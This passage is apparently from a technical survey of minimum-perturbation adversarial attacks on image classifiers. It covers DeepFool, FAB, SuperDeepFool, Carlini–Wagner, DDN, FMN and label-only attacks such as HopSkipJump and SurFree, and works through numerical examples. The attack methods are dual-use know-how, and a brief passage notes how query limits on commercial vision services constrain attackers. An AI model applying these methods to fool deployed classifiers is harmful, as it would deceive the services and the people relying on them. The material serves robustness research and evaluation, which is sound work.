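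The choice of norm affects how much a turning gradient matters. The l-infinity version of DeepFool changes every value by |f|/‖∇f‖₁ in the direction given by the gradient's sign. From (3, 2), it moves to (2, 1), then (1.667, 0.667), and converges to (1.618, 0.618), the nearest boundary point in l-infinity, at a distance of 1.382. The gradient still turns by about 13 degrees, but its signs stay the same, so all the steps go in the same direction. In a network with thousands of inputs, some signs will usually change between steps.

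### The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack

Croce and Hein designed FAB to follow the boundary while staying close to the original image. At each iteration, FAB picks the nearest flat approximation to the boundary, as DeepFool does.

FAB then projects onto the flat boundary more carefully than DeepFool, which moves as if pixels could take any value and clips the result to the valid range afterwards. Suppose an image has two pixels with values (0.1, 0.6) and the boundary is the line where they add up to 0.3. Without limits on pixel values, the shortest l2 move to the line lowers both by 0.2, to (−0.1, 0.4). Clipping gives (0, 0.4), which adds up to 0.4 and so misses the boundary. FAB instead finds the nearest valid image on the line, (0, 0.3). This takes about as long as sorting the pixels. If the flat boundary contains no valid images, FAB sets each pixel to whichever end of the valid range brings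 the image closer to the boundary.

Clipping also changes a perturbation's direction. Paiton and colleagues reproduced two earlier methods that built sets of perpendicular directions and then clipped the resulting images. In tests on 100 images of handwritten digits, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular after clipping.

The next change is a pull towards the original image. Let P be the projection onto the current flat boundary, x the current point and x₀ the original image. Apart from a small overshoot, FAB's update is

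x′ = (1 − α)P(x) + αP(x₀)

P(x) is the point DeepFool would move to, apart from the clipping. P(x₀) is the point on the same flat boundary closest to the original image. The weight α is d/(d + d₀), where d and d₀ are the distances from x and x₀ to the flat boundary, but Croce and Hein cap it at 0.1 on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. They keep it small because the flat approximation comes from the gradient at x and may be inaccurate further away.

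In the worked example, the pull first matters on the second step, when x is (2.231, 0.846). DeepFool would move to P(x) = (2.099, 0.498), while P(x₀) is (2.389, 0.388). The distance from x to P(x) is 0.372 and the distance from x₀ to P(x₀) is 1.724, which would make α 0.18, so the cap of 0.1 applies. Without the overshoot, FAB moves to 0.9 × (2.099, 0.498) + 0.1 × (2.389, 0.388) = (2.128, 0.487). This is slightly closer than DeepFool's point to the true nearest point, (2.789, 0.359).

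FAB also continues after it finds a misclassified point. It records the point if it is the closest to the original image so far, moves a tenth of the way back towards that image, and searches again from there. Croce and Hein call this move the backward step. A single run can therefore find a series of adversarial examples, each of which can be closer than the last.

When the iterations end, FAB shortens the best perturbation by searching along the straight line from the adversarial example back to the original image. It estimates where this line crosses the boundary by assuming that the gap between the logits of the wrong and correct classes changes at a constant rate. If the wrong class leads by 1 at the adversarial example and trails by 4 at the original image, the estimate is a fifth of the way back. FAB checks the estimate with one forward pass and narrows the interval, and does this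 three times in all. It can also restart from a random point half as far from the original image as the best example found so far.

Croce and Hein added these changes to DeepFool in stages, on a digit classifier adversarially trained against l-infinity attacks. The pull alone strengthened the attack, and adding the backward step and the restarts strengthened it further. The attack with the backward step was weaker when the pull was removed. Across six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five l2 budgets for each, average robust accuracy was 56.1% under DeepFool and 36.4% under FAB with ten restarts.

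The improvement requires more computation, since each iteration needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and FAB runs for a fixed number of iterations instead of stopping at the first success. The standard version also needs a gradient for every class, which is slow with ImageNet's thousand classes. For such datasets, Croce and Hein offer a version that projects onto the boundary with one chosen class at a time, starting with the most probable wrong class. Any wrong label still counts as a success, and Scionis and colleagues note that a target class in this setting only guides the search.

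### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool handles the two properties with two separate steps. It first runs DeepFool until the label changes, which gives a point x̃ on or just past the boundary. It then computes the boundary's normal at x̃, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along it:

x = x₀ + [(x̃ − x₀)·w/‖w‖²] w

With two classes, w is ∇f(x̃). With more than two, w is the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's logit. If the model still gives x the original label, the attack runs DeepFool again from x and repeats the projection.

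This projection multiplies the perturbation's length by the cosine of its angle to the normal. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary stays the same, and any other becomes shorter. When x̃ lies on the boundary, the result is the point closest to x₀ on the boundary's flat approximation at x̃. SuperDeepFool moves all the way to this point, while FAB moves only a small part of the way towards the same kind of point, P(x₀), at each iteration.

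In the worked example, x̃ is (2.094, 0.478), the perturbation is (−0.906, −1.522) and w is (0.478, 2.094). The calculation is:

- (x̃ − x₀)·w = −0.433 − 3.188 = −3.621
- ‖w‖² = 0.228 + 4.384 = 4.613
- New perturbation: (−3.621/4.613) × (0.478, 2.094) = (−0.375, −1.644)

The new length is 1.686, down from 1.772. The new point is (2.625, 0.356), where f is −0.064, so the label has changed and SuperDeepFool stops. The perturbation goes slightly past the boundary, and shrinking it to end on the boundary gives a length of 1.661, within 0.4% of the true minimum.

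Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating the steps. In the table, SDF(m, n) means m DeepFool steps followed by n projections. They recommend SDF(∞, 1), which runs DeepFool to the boundary before each projection. All the results are for CIFAR-10, but the perturbation sizes and gradient counts come from a small convolutional network and the cosines from ResNet-18. A cosine of 1 means that the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary.

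| Attack | Median l2 perturbation | Gradient computations | Cosine with the normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 | 0.14 |
| SDF(1, 1) | 0.13 | 22 | 0.63 |
| SDF(1, 3) | 0.14 | 26 | 0.61 |
| SDF(3, 1) | 0.11 | 30 | 0.70 |
| SDF(∞, 1) | 0.10 | 32 | 0.72 |

A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so DeepFool's perturbations on ResNet-18 ran almost parallel to the boundary. SuperDeepFool raised the cosine to 0.72, but that is still an angle of 44 degrees, which suggests that its perturbations were not minimal either. On LeNet, a much simpler network, DeepFool already reached 0.89, and SuperDeepFool raised this only to 0.92. Repeating the projection three times did not help. The researchers speculate that extra projections undo some of DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

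The gains over DeepFool were larger on ImageNet. On an ordinary ResNet-50, the median perturbation fell from 0.31 to 0.09, while the number of gradient computations rose from 23 to 37. On an adversarially trained model, the median perturbation fell from 1.36 to 0.80.

A line search shrinks the finished perturbation until it ends on the boundary, which helps to separate DeepFool's two errors, overshooting the boundary and going in the wrong direction. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the line search cut DeepFool's perturbation from 0.19 to 0.16. SuperDeepFool with the same line search reached 0.09, so most of DeepFool's excess came from going in the wrong direction. On one adversarially trained network, the line search cut DeepFool's perturbation from 1.36 to 1.13, and SuperDeepFool's was only a little smaller, at 1.04, so most of the excess came from overshooting.

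SuperDeepFool alternates DeepFool's steps with projections, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues have no proof that this finds even a local minimum. They do prove that, under certain conditions, DeepFool's steps converge to the boundary, and that repeated projections either align the perturbation with the gradient or shrink it to zero. They designed the attack for untargeted l2 perturbations, but a simple l-infinity version also found smaller perturbations than DeepFool on two defended networks, with medians of 0.019 against 0.031 and 0.027 against 0.043.

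DeepFool's errors matter for research that uses it to measure distance to the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small patch. Max-pooling raised the median distance from 0.40 to 0.90 when measured with DeepFool, but only from 0.16 to 0.21 when measured with SuperDeepFool.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the distance from inputs to the decision boundary during training. The distance rose sharply after the first pass through the data and then declined, even while the networks were still becoming more accurate. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. The finding is plausible, but DeepFool's error could change as a network trains, so the measurements are worth repeating with a more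 accurate attack.

### What curvature does to a flat approximation

All three attacks approximate a curved boundary with a flat one. A boundary that bends like a circle of radius R has a curvature of 1/R. At a sideways distance t from the point of contact, it is roughly t²/(2R) away from its flat approximation, so the error grows with the square of the distance. In the worked example, the boundary has a radius of curvature of about 11 at the nearest point but only 5 where DeepFool lands.

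An image has thousands of dimensions, and the boundary can bend by a different amount in each direction along its surface. These amounts are called the principal curvatures. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) uses them to approximate the boundary near a point as a paraboloid, a surface shaped like a bowl or a saddle. It argues that the curvature can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

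Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks are linear within each of a huge number of small regions, so a projection step is exact if it stays inside one region. Their boundaries consist of flat pieces, so *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) defines their curvature by the angle between neighbouring pieces. It also shows that the size of the gradient alone doesn't determine this curvature, so an attacker can't tell from the length of a DeepFool step whether the flat approximation is good.

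*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) measured the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on two networks. It was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, and different images largely shared the curved directions. Adversarial perturbations tended to lie in these curved directions, where the flat approximation used in boundary projection is least accurate. When projected onto 200 shared directions, the perturbations kept 0.64 of their length on one network and 0.60 on the other, compared with 0.25 for random noise.

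Paiton and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern near 50 CIFAR-10 images, where the boundary was much more curved within sets of adversarial directions than within sets of random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary much flatter, and the type of training affected curvature more than the architecture did. Because their calculation needs second derivatives, they trained networks with a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the exact values may not carry over to ReLU networks.

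They also argue that earlier curvature formulas are wrong, including the 2016 formula in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*. This criticism seems too strong. They tested the formulas on spheres, where every curvature along the surface should be 1 divided by the radius. For a circle of radius 0.1, the correct answer is 10, and the 2016 formula had an average error of 5. The formula would have this average error if it gave 10 along the circle and an extra 0 for the perpendicular direction. The same explanation fits all nine spheres they tested, so the formula appears to work once the extra zero is removed. Fawzi and colleagues print a version that does not scale the gradient to length one, which would be a real error if their code did the same.

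Both studies report that the boundary near ordinary images tends to have negative curvature, but they appear to use opposite sign conventions. A boundary that wraps around the image has negative curvature in the formula that Fawzi and colleagues give, while Paiton and colleagues call the same shape positive. So it is still unclear whether the boundary of an ordinary network mostly bends around the image or away from it.

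If curvature makes DeepFool's perturbations too long, they should be closer in length to SuperDeepFool's on adversarially trained networks, which have flatter boundaries. The results mostly fit this prediction. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations were 1.9 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on an ordinary network, and 1.3, 1.9 and 1.2 times as long on three adversarially trained ones. On ImageNet, the ratio was 3.4 for the ordinary network and 1.7 for the adversarially trained one.

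The max-pooling experiment doesn't fit. The network with max-pooling had lower curvature by the measure Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues used (14.9 compared with 22.8), yet DeepFool's perturbations were 4.3 times as long as SuperDeepFool's on that network and only 2.5 times as long on the network without it. Their measure describes how quickly the gradient changes near the original images, which may reveal little about the boundary itself. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) instead measures how much boundary there is near the data. It found that more accurate convolutional networks had smaller boundaries, but it did not measure their curvature.

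Curvature may also help an attacker. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tracked a label-only attack on 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack's intermediate examples lay in regions of higher average curvature than those of the comparison attacks, and its perturbations shrank faster, especially early on. The study estimated curvature from the second derivatives of the loss, so its estimates have the same weakness as the max-pooling measurements. It also does not establish that higher curvature made the perturbations shrink faster.

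## Smallest-perturbation attacks built from ordinary optimisation

DeepFool and its successors look for small perturbations by approximating the decision boundary. Other attacks look for them with standard methods for constrained optimisation, using the gradient of a loss to choose a direction. The requirement that the model misclassify the image is a hard constraint to enforce. PGD can enforce a size limit by projection, but projecting onto the set of misclassified images would mean finding the nearest one, which is the original problem.

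### The penalty method

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, replaced the constraint with a penalty. They designed their attack for a chosen target class, but the untargeted l2 version is:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · max(f_y(x + δ) − f_max(x + δ), 0)

The second term is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, and it drops to zero once the attack succeeds. The constant c weights this term against the size of the perturbation.

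The earlier linear classifier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, gives the input (3, 4) a score of 20. The score falls by 5 for each unit of l2 distance towards the boundary, so the objective for a perturbation of length r is r² + c(20 − 5r) up to the boundary at r = 4. This is lowest at r = 2.5c. With c = 1, the attack stops at r = 2.5, where the score is still 7.5, so it fails. Any c of 1.6 or more takes it exactly to the boundary. If every logit were ten times larger, the threshold would be 0.16, so the right c depends on the model and the image.

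A huge constant would work for a linear classifier, but in a neural network it makes the first steps follow the steepest fall in loss, with distance having almost no influence. The search then settles on a larger perturbation than necessary. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were larger. They therefore use the smallest constant that works, and 70% of the time this gave a result within 5% of the one from the best constant.

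Finding that constant requires running the whole attack repeatedly. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to try 20 constants per image, with 10,000 steps for each. The version in the software library *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) also uses an outer loop to update the constant and an inner loop to minimise the objective, and it keeps the smallest successful perturbation. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found that the best constants for MNIST images ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000.

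The choice of loss matters here too, but for a different reason than in PGD. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses and found that the logit margin gave the smallest perturbations and cross-entropy the largest, about three times as large. A single constant has to balance the two terms throughout the search, and it can't do this with a loss based on probabilities because the gradient changes too much. The average gradient of such a loss was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a constant large enough to move the search away from the original image is far too large near the adversarial example. Logits change almost linearly along the same path, so the margin's gradient stays much steadier.

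To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner search over a new variable w and set x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1). They then round the result to the 256 levels of a real image file. Their perturbations are so small that rounding can weaken the attack, but whenever this happened, they were able to repair it by adjusting one pixel at a time.

### Adjusting the constant during the search

An augmented Lagrangian method avoids the outer loop by treating the constant as a multiplier that it updates during the search. In the linear example, a multiplier of 1 gives a best perturbation of length 2.5, which leaves a score of 7.5. Raising the multiplier by 0.05 times that score, to 1.375, increases the best length to 3.44. Further updates give 3.79 and 3.92, approaching the correct value of 4. "Augmented" refers to an extra penalty on the constraint violation, which makes these updates more stable.

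The textbook augmented Lagrangian method solves each minimisation fully before it updates the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that this is too slow to compete with existing attacks. Its attack, ALMA, updates the perturbation and the multipliers together at every step, smooths the multipliers with a moving average, and adapts the learning rate to the distance measure. Because the distance is a term in the objective, ALMA also works with measures of visual similarity that have no simple projection.

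PDPGD (primal-dual proximal gradient descent) also updates the perturbation and the multiplier together. Its proximal steps handle norms that gradient descent handles badly. The gradient of the l1 norm is as large for a tiny change as for a big one, so ordinary steps keep jumping over zero and leave many tiny changes behind. A proximal step for l1 instead moves each change towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. If the amount is 0.04, changes of 0.30, −0.02 and 0.05 become 0.26, 0 and 0.01. For l0, the usual proximal step sets small changes to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Scionis and colleagues replaced this step with a smoother rule to get sparser perturbations.

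The l0 norm is the hardest to handle because a count of changed values has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner ran their l2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least. The sigma-zero attack replaces the count with a smooth approximation, the sum of δᵢ²/(δᵢ² + σ) over all values, where δᵢ is the change to value i. With σ at 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack also sets changes below a threshold to zero, raising the threshold after a success and lowering it after a failure.

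### A radius that moves

DDN (decoupled direction and norm) applies the same success-or-failure rule to the size of the perturbation. Each iteration adds a step of fixed length along the cross-entropy gradient, then rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the current image fools the model, ε shrinks by 5%, and otherwise it grows by 5%. When successes and failures alternate, ε still shrinks slightly, because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975. DDN has no constant to find, and the size of the gradient no longer matters unless it is zero.

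Rony and colleagues compared DDN with Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool on undefended networks. The table gives median l2 perturbations. The full version of Carlini and Wagner's attack searched over nine constants, and the short version used only one.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, full | 1.41 | 0.145 | 0.398 | 21,309 to 54,007 |
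| Carlini and Wagner, short | 1.64 | 0.162 | 0.959 | 48 to 100 |
| DDN, 100 steps | 1.45 | 0.133 | 0.323 | 100 |
| DeepFool | 2.29 | 0.150 | 0.266 | 25 to 98 |

DDN roughly matched or beat the full attack in far less time, taking about ten minutes on 1,000 ImageNet images, compared with over 35 hours for the full attack. DeepFool had the lowest median perturbation on ImageNet, although it failed on 1.5% of the images. Part of its lead over DDN may be because DDN rounded pixel values to 256 levels at every step.

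Rony and colleagues remark that DeepFool seems to do worse on adversarially trained models, but their results show this on MNIST and the opposite on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, DeepFool's median perturbation was 1.6 times that of a 1,000-step DDN on an ordinary network and 2.8 times on an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, with wide residual networks, the ratio fell from 3.1 to 1.6, which is consistent with adversarially trained networks having flatter boundaries.

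FMN, by Pintor and colleagues, extends this approach to the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms. DDN always stretches or shrinks the perturbation to exactly ε, which gets in the way of exploration under the sparse norms. FMN only shrinks perturbations that exceed the limit. It also uses the logit margin instead of cross-entropy, and reduces both the step length and the rate at which ε changes as the attack proceeds. Write L for the correct class's lead, g for its gradient and γ for the rate of change. The limit then follows these rules:

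- Before the first success, ε = ‖δ‖ₚ + L/‖g‖_q, which is the current size plus the estimated distance still to go.
- If the current point fails after an earlier success, ε grows to ε(1 + γ).
- If the current point succeeds, ε shrinks to ε(1 − γ), or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

As an example in l2, suppose the boundary is the curve x₁x₂ = 1 and the attack starts at (3, 2). There L = x₁x₂ − 1 is 5 and g is (2, 3), with length 3.606, so the first limit is 5/3.606 = 1.387. A step of length 1 against the gradient leads to (2.445, 1.168), where L is 1.856 and the gradient has length 2.710. The attack has not succeeded, so the next limit is 1 + 1.856/2.710 = 1.685. The table continues the run, with the step length held at 1 and γ at 0.05 for simplicity.

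| Step | Limit ε | Point reached | L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.387 | (2.445, 1.168) | 1.856 | Failure |
| 2 | 1.685 | (2.167, 0.535) | 0.160 | Failure |
| 3 | 1.757 | (2.292, 0.392) | −0.101 | Success |
| 4 | 1.669 | (2.466, 0.419) | 0.033 | Failure |
| 5 | 1.752 | (2.538, 0.310) | −0.213 | Success |
| 6 | 1.665 | (2.646, 0.373) | −0.012 | Success |

After six steps, FMN's perturbation has length 1.665, within 1% of the true minimum of 1.655, whereas DeepFool stopped at 1.772 on the same problem. FMN does better because each step pushes the point outwards and sideways, and the projection then removes the outward part. The point therefore moves around a circle centred on the original input until the perturbation is perpendicular to the boundary. SuperDeepFool imposes the same condition with an explicit projection, but FMN reaches it without computing a projection onto the boundary.

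FMN's gains on real networks depended on the norm. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with settings tuned for each image, FMN's median l1 perturbation was 3.04 and FAB's was 4.79. In l2, the medians were 0.61 for FMN, 0.64 for DDN, 0.66 for FAB and 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. In l-infinity, FMN and FAB had nearly equal medians. FMN did less well on some MNIST models. On one, DDN's median was 0.79 and FMN's was 0.94, a gap that Pintor and colleagues attribute to noisy gradients and flat regions around the images. The initial limit ε can also be changed. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes FMN's settings automatically, starts ε at infinity so that nothing restricts the early steps.

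### APGD-min

Scionis and colleagues (2026) built APGD-min by letting APGD's radius change during the attack. The first radius is set using FMN's estimate of the distance to the boundary. From the point (3, 2), the l-infinity version would start with a radius of 5/(2 + 3) = 1, while the true minimum distance is 1.382. The attack then uses APGD's usual steps to increase cross-entropy or DLR, and it shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure.

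APGD-min adapts APGD's step rule to a changing radius in two ways. It scales the step size in proportion to the radius, and when it halves the step size at a checkpoint, it returns to the best adversarial example found so far instead of the point with the highest loss.

APGD-min is a minimum-norm attack that combines a step rule designed for fixed budgets with a distance formula from boundary projection. The formula only limits how far the attack may go, and the loss still determines the direction, so APGD-min is not geometry-based. FMN had already borrowed the same distance estimate in 2021. With APGD-min, the best-known loss-maximising attack needs only a few changes to search for the smallest perturbation.

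The combination seems useful. Scionis and colleagues used a greedy procedure to divide 12,000 queries per image among a pool of minimum-norm attacks. APGD-min received 9,000 of them for l1, 7,500 for l-infinity and 2,900 for l2, where the rest went to primal-dual attacks and ALMA. The procedure favours attacks that succeed where others fail, so a large share doesn't necessarily mean APGD-min is the best attack to run alone.

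### Taking attacks apart

In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues split eight known attacks into six kinds of part and tried every combination to see which parts matter.

| Part | Options |
|---|---|
| Loss | Cross-entropy, Carlini and Wagner's, DLR, or only the correct class's logit |
| Rule for combining logit gradients | DeepFool's, JSMA's, or none |
| Norm that shapes each step | l0, l2 or l-infinity |
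| Optimiser | Plain gradient descent, Adam, APGD's, or FAB's backward step |
| Random start | Yes or no |
| Carlini and Wagner's tanh variable | Yes or no |

JSMA is an older l0 attack that changes the most influential pixels one at a time. Adam is a general-purpose optimiser that adapts the step size for each value separately. Combining the options gives 576 attacks, 568 of them new. The options do not include the moving radius used by DDN and FMN.

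Sheatsley and colleagues ran the attacks on ordinary and adversarially trained models, using three image datasets and four datasets of phishing sites, network traffic or malware. They defined an attack's budget as the perturbation's size plus a weight times the running time, so a threat model consists of a norm and a weight on time. For each setting, they plotted each attack's accuracy curve against budget, then made a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each budget. They ranked each attack by the area between its own curve and the combined curve.

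No attack was best in every setting. Rankings carried over fairly well between threat models with the same norm, but poorly between l0 and l-infinity, and the CIFAR-10 rankings bore little relation to those for other datasets. Adversarial training could also change the rankings drastically. On MNIST with an l2 budget and no weight on time, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445 on the adversarially trained one.

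To find out which parts mattered, the researchers made 1,690 comparisons between two options for the same part, each under one condition, such as a particular dataset. About 90% showed a statistically significant difference. Some results were clear:

- The tanh variable was worse in all 86 significant comparisons that involved it. It hurt l-infinity attacks most visibly.
- Adam won half of the 503 significant comparisons between optimisers. Plain gradient descent won a third.
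- Random starts helped in 51 of 83 comparisons, but they ruin l0 attacks, because they use up most of the budget before the search begins.
- Steps shaped by the l-infinity norm beat those shaped by l2 in 21 of 42 comparisons even when the budget was in l2.

The results for losses are harder to trust. Cross-entropy beat DLR in 96% of pairings on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, compared with about half on ordinary ones. Croce and Hein found that DLR did better on average across 43 defended models. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest that cross-entropy works well against models trained with it, but many of Croce and Hein's models were also trained with it. Croce and Hein's results seem the better guide for image classifiers because they cover a larger set of published defences.

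On CIFAR-10, using no special rule also beat DeepFool's rule more often on adversarially trained models (74% of pairings) than on ordinary ones (30%). This is weak evidence against boundary projection because, according to the study's description, the assembled attacks rescale each l2 step to a standard length, which would discard the distance estimate DeepFool uses to set how far it moves. The study also switched off FAB's pull towards the original image.

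### What the strongest attacks share

Cinà and colleagues looked for common features among the top attacks in AttackBench, their benchmark of existing attacks. Nearly all of these attacks, including sigma-zero, FMN, PDPGD, DDN and APGD, normalise the gradient or use only its direction, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect the size of the step. The top attacks also shrink their steps as they run, either on a preset schedule or when progress stalls, and no attack that ranked first used a constant step size.

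This is a correlation across whole attacks, which differ in many other ways, while Sheatsley and colleagues could change one part at a time. The two studies also appear to disagree about Adam, since few of AttackBench's top attacks use it or momentum. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which has much the same effect as normalising it. Adam would then add less to an attack that already normalises its gradient and shrinks its steps. Carlini and Wagner's own tests are consistent with this, since plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam found equally good perturbations, though Adam found them much faster.

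## Attacks that see only the model's answers

The attacks described so far all need gradients, but some commercial image-recognition services return only a label. An attacker who sees only labels can't tell whether a small change has raised the loss, because almost every small change leaves the label unchanged. Labels are enough to find the decision boundary, though, so most label-only attacks follow the boundary to search for the smallest perturbation.

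A query here is one image sent to the model. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gives Google's vision service as an example of a limit on queries. The service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 20,000 queries would have taken about 11 minutes. A service could also block accounts that send thousands of nearly identical images, which is probably the bigger obstacle.

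### Finding the boundary from labels

The attacker starts with one misclassified image. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues blend the original with more and more random noise until the label changes. For a targeted attack, they start from a real image of the target class. A binary search along the line between the starting image and the original then finds a boundary point. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of its length.

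For the earlier linear classifier, with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 and input (3, 4), the smallest l2 perturbation that changes the label has length 4. An attacker who knows that (3, −4) has the other label can run a binary search between the two points. The midpoint, (3, 0), has the original label, so the search next tries (3, −2), which has the other label. The search converges to (3, −1), which is on the boundary but at distance 5 from the input.

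The Boundary Attack, which Brendel, Rauber and Bethge introduced in 2017, starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and improves it by a random walk. Each random step brings the image slightly closer to the original. The attack keeps the step if the model still misclassifies the new image, and otherwise discards it and tries another. The image gradually moves along the decision boundary towards the original. The attack isn't geometry-based, because it never estimates which way the boundary faces. Chen and colleagues point out that it wastes information, because a rejected step also shows where the boundary is.

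### Estimating the normal

HopSkipJump, the attack that Chen and colleagues propose, uses the answers on both sides of the boundary. Let x_b be a boundary point, u₁ to u_B random directions of length 1, and δ a small distance. Write φ = 1 if the model misclassifies an image and φ = −1 if it gives the original label. The estimate of the boundary's normal is

v = (1/B) Σ φ(x_b + δuᵢ) uᵢ

The φ flips any random direction that points away from the misclassified side. The parts of the directions that run along the boundary then tend to cancel, while the parts that run across it add up. The qFool attack, from *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019), uses the same estimate, as does the later GeoDA attack.

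Here are four probes around (3, −1) in the linear example:

| Probe direction | Label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Original | (−1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | Original | (0, −1) |
| (0.6, −0.8) | Wrong | (0.6, −0.8) |
| (−0.96, −0.28) | Wrong | (−0.96, −0.28) |

The contributions add up to (−1.36, −2.08). The true normal points along (−3, −4), so the estimate is only about 4 degrees off.

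The normal is much harder to estimate for images. With B probes of a flat boundary in d dimensions, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true normals is roughly √(2B/(2B + πd)). With 100 probes, this is 0.14 for a CIFAR-10 image, an angle of 82 degrees, and 0.02 for an ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels, nearly a right angle.

One remedy is to draw the probes from a smaller space. Liu and colleagues use low-frequency patterns because Fawzi and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations concentrate in a limited set of directions. Sampling at a quarter of the resolution in both height and width cuts the number of dimensions by a factor of 16, which makes the cosine about four times larger if the normal lies in the smaller space. The probes cannot detect any part of the normal outside that space.

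The length of the probes matters too, because a binary search never ends exactly on the boundary. *PopSkipJump* (2021), which adapts HopSkipJump to classifiers with random outputs, gives the original attack's probe length as √d times the tolerance of the binary search. The factor √d is needed because a random direction has only about 1/√d of its length along the normal, so shorter probes would nearly all land on the same side. Longer probes are more affected by the boundary's curvature. HopSkipJump also subtracts the average of φ from each answer, which reduces the noise when more probes land on one side than the other. qFool instead adjusts the probe length until about half of the probes land on each side.

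### From a normal to a step

DeepFool computes the length of its step from the score, which a label-only attacker can't see. The known boundary point makes up for this, because SuperDeepFool's projection needs only that point and the normal. With the estimated normal v scaled to length 1, the projection from the original image x₀ leads to

x₀ + [(x_b − x₀)·v] v

In the example, x_b − x₀ is (0, −5) and v is (−0.547, −0.837), so the formula gives a distance of 4.18. qFool uses a binary search along v from the original image, instead of this distance, to find where the label changes, which in the example is after 4.01. It then estimates a new normal at that point and repeats the process. GeoDA works the same way and extends the step to other norms using the dual norm.

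If the boundary is flat, the length of a perturbation along the estimated normal is the minimum distance divided by the cosine of the estimate's angular error. An error of 4 degrees barely lengthens the perturbation, one of 60 degrees doubles it, and one of 82 degrees makes it about seven times as long. qFool therefore needs good estimates, and in each iteration it adds probes until more would shrink the perturbation too little to justify them.

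HopSkipJump steps from the boundary point instead of the original image. At iteration t, it moves along v by ‖x_b − x₀‖/√t, halving this length until the new point is misclassified, and then runs a binary search back towards the original. In the example, the first step leads to (0.26, −5.18), and the search finds a boundary point 4.26 away from the input, which is less progress than qFool makes with the same normal. But HopSkipJump adds each estimate to its existing direction, so errors in successive estimates can partly cancel. It starts with 100 probes per estimate and increases the number in proportion to √t, reaching 1,000 at the hundredth iteration.

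Chen and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure converges to a perturbation perpendicular to the boundary. The proof assumes two classes, a smooth boundary, exact gradients, and step sizes that shrink as 1/t^q, with q strictly between 1/2 and 1. The actual attack uses q = 1/2, just outside that range, and estimates the normals to the boundary, so the theorem motivates the attack but doesn't guarantee that it converges.

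Later attacks do not assume that the boundary is flat. CGBA, from 2023, searches along a semicircle whose diameter runs from the original image to the current boundary point, in the plane that contains the estimated normal. Every other point on this path is closer to the original than the current boundary point is. The path starts at a misclassified point and ends at the original, so it must cross the boundary, however curved the boundary is. If the boundary is flat and the normal is exact, the semicircle passes through the nearest boundary point.

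### Searching without a normal

SurFree avoids the queries needed to estimate normals by turning the perturbation in one random plane at a time. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 black-box attacks, describes its geometry. The attack picks a random direction at right angles to the current perturbation, and the two directions define a plane. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line, and some turn within the plane makes the perturbation perpendicular to that line. If the angle of this turn is ψ, the perturbation's length is multiplied by cos ψ.

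The two-dimensional example has only one plane. Turning the perturbation from (3, 4) to (3, −1) by 37 degrees shortens it from 5 to 5 × 0.8 = 4, the true minimum. A CIFAR-10 image would need 3,071 turns to be sure of reaching the minimum, even with a perfectly flat boundary. SurFree has the advantage that it can start reducing the perturbation at once, while HopSkipJump uses its first hundred or so queries to estimate a single normal. SurFree also restricts its search to a smaller space to make each turn more useful.

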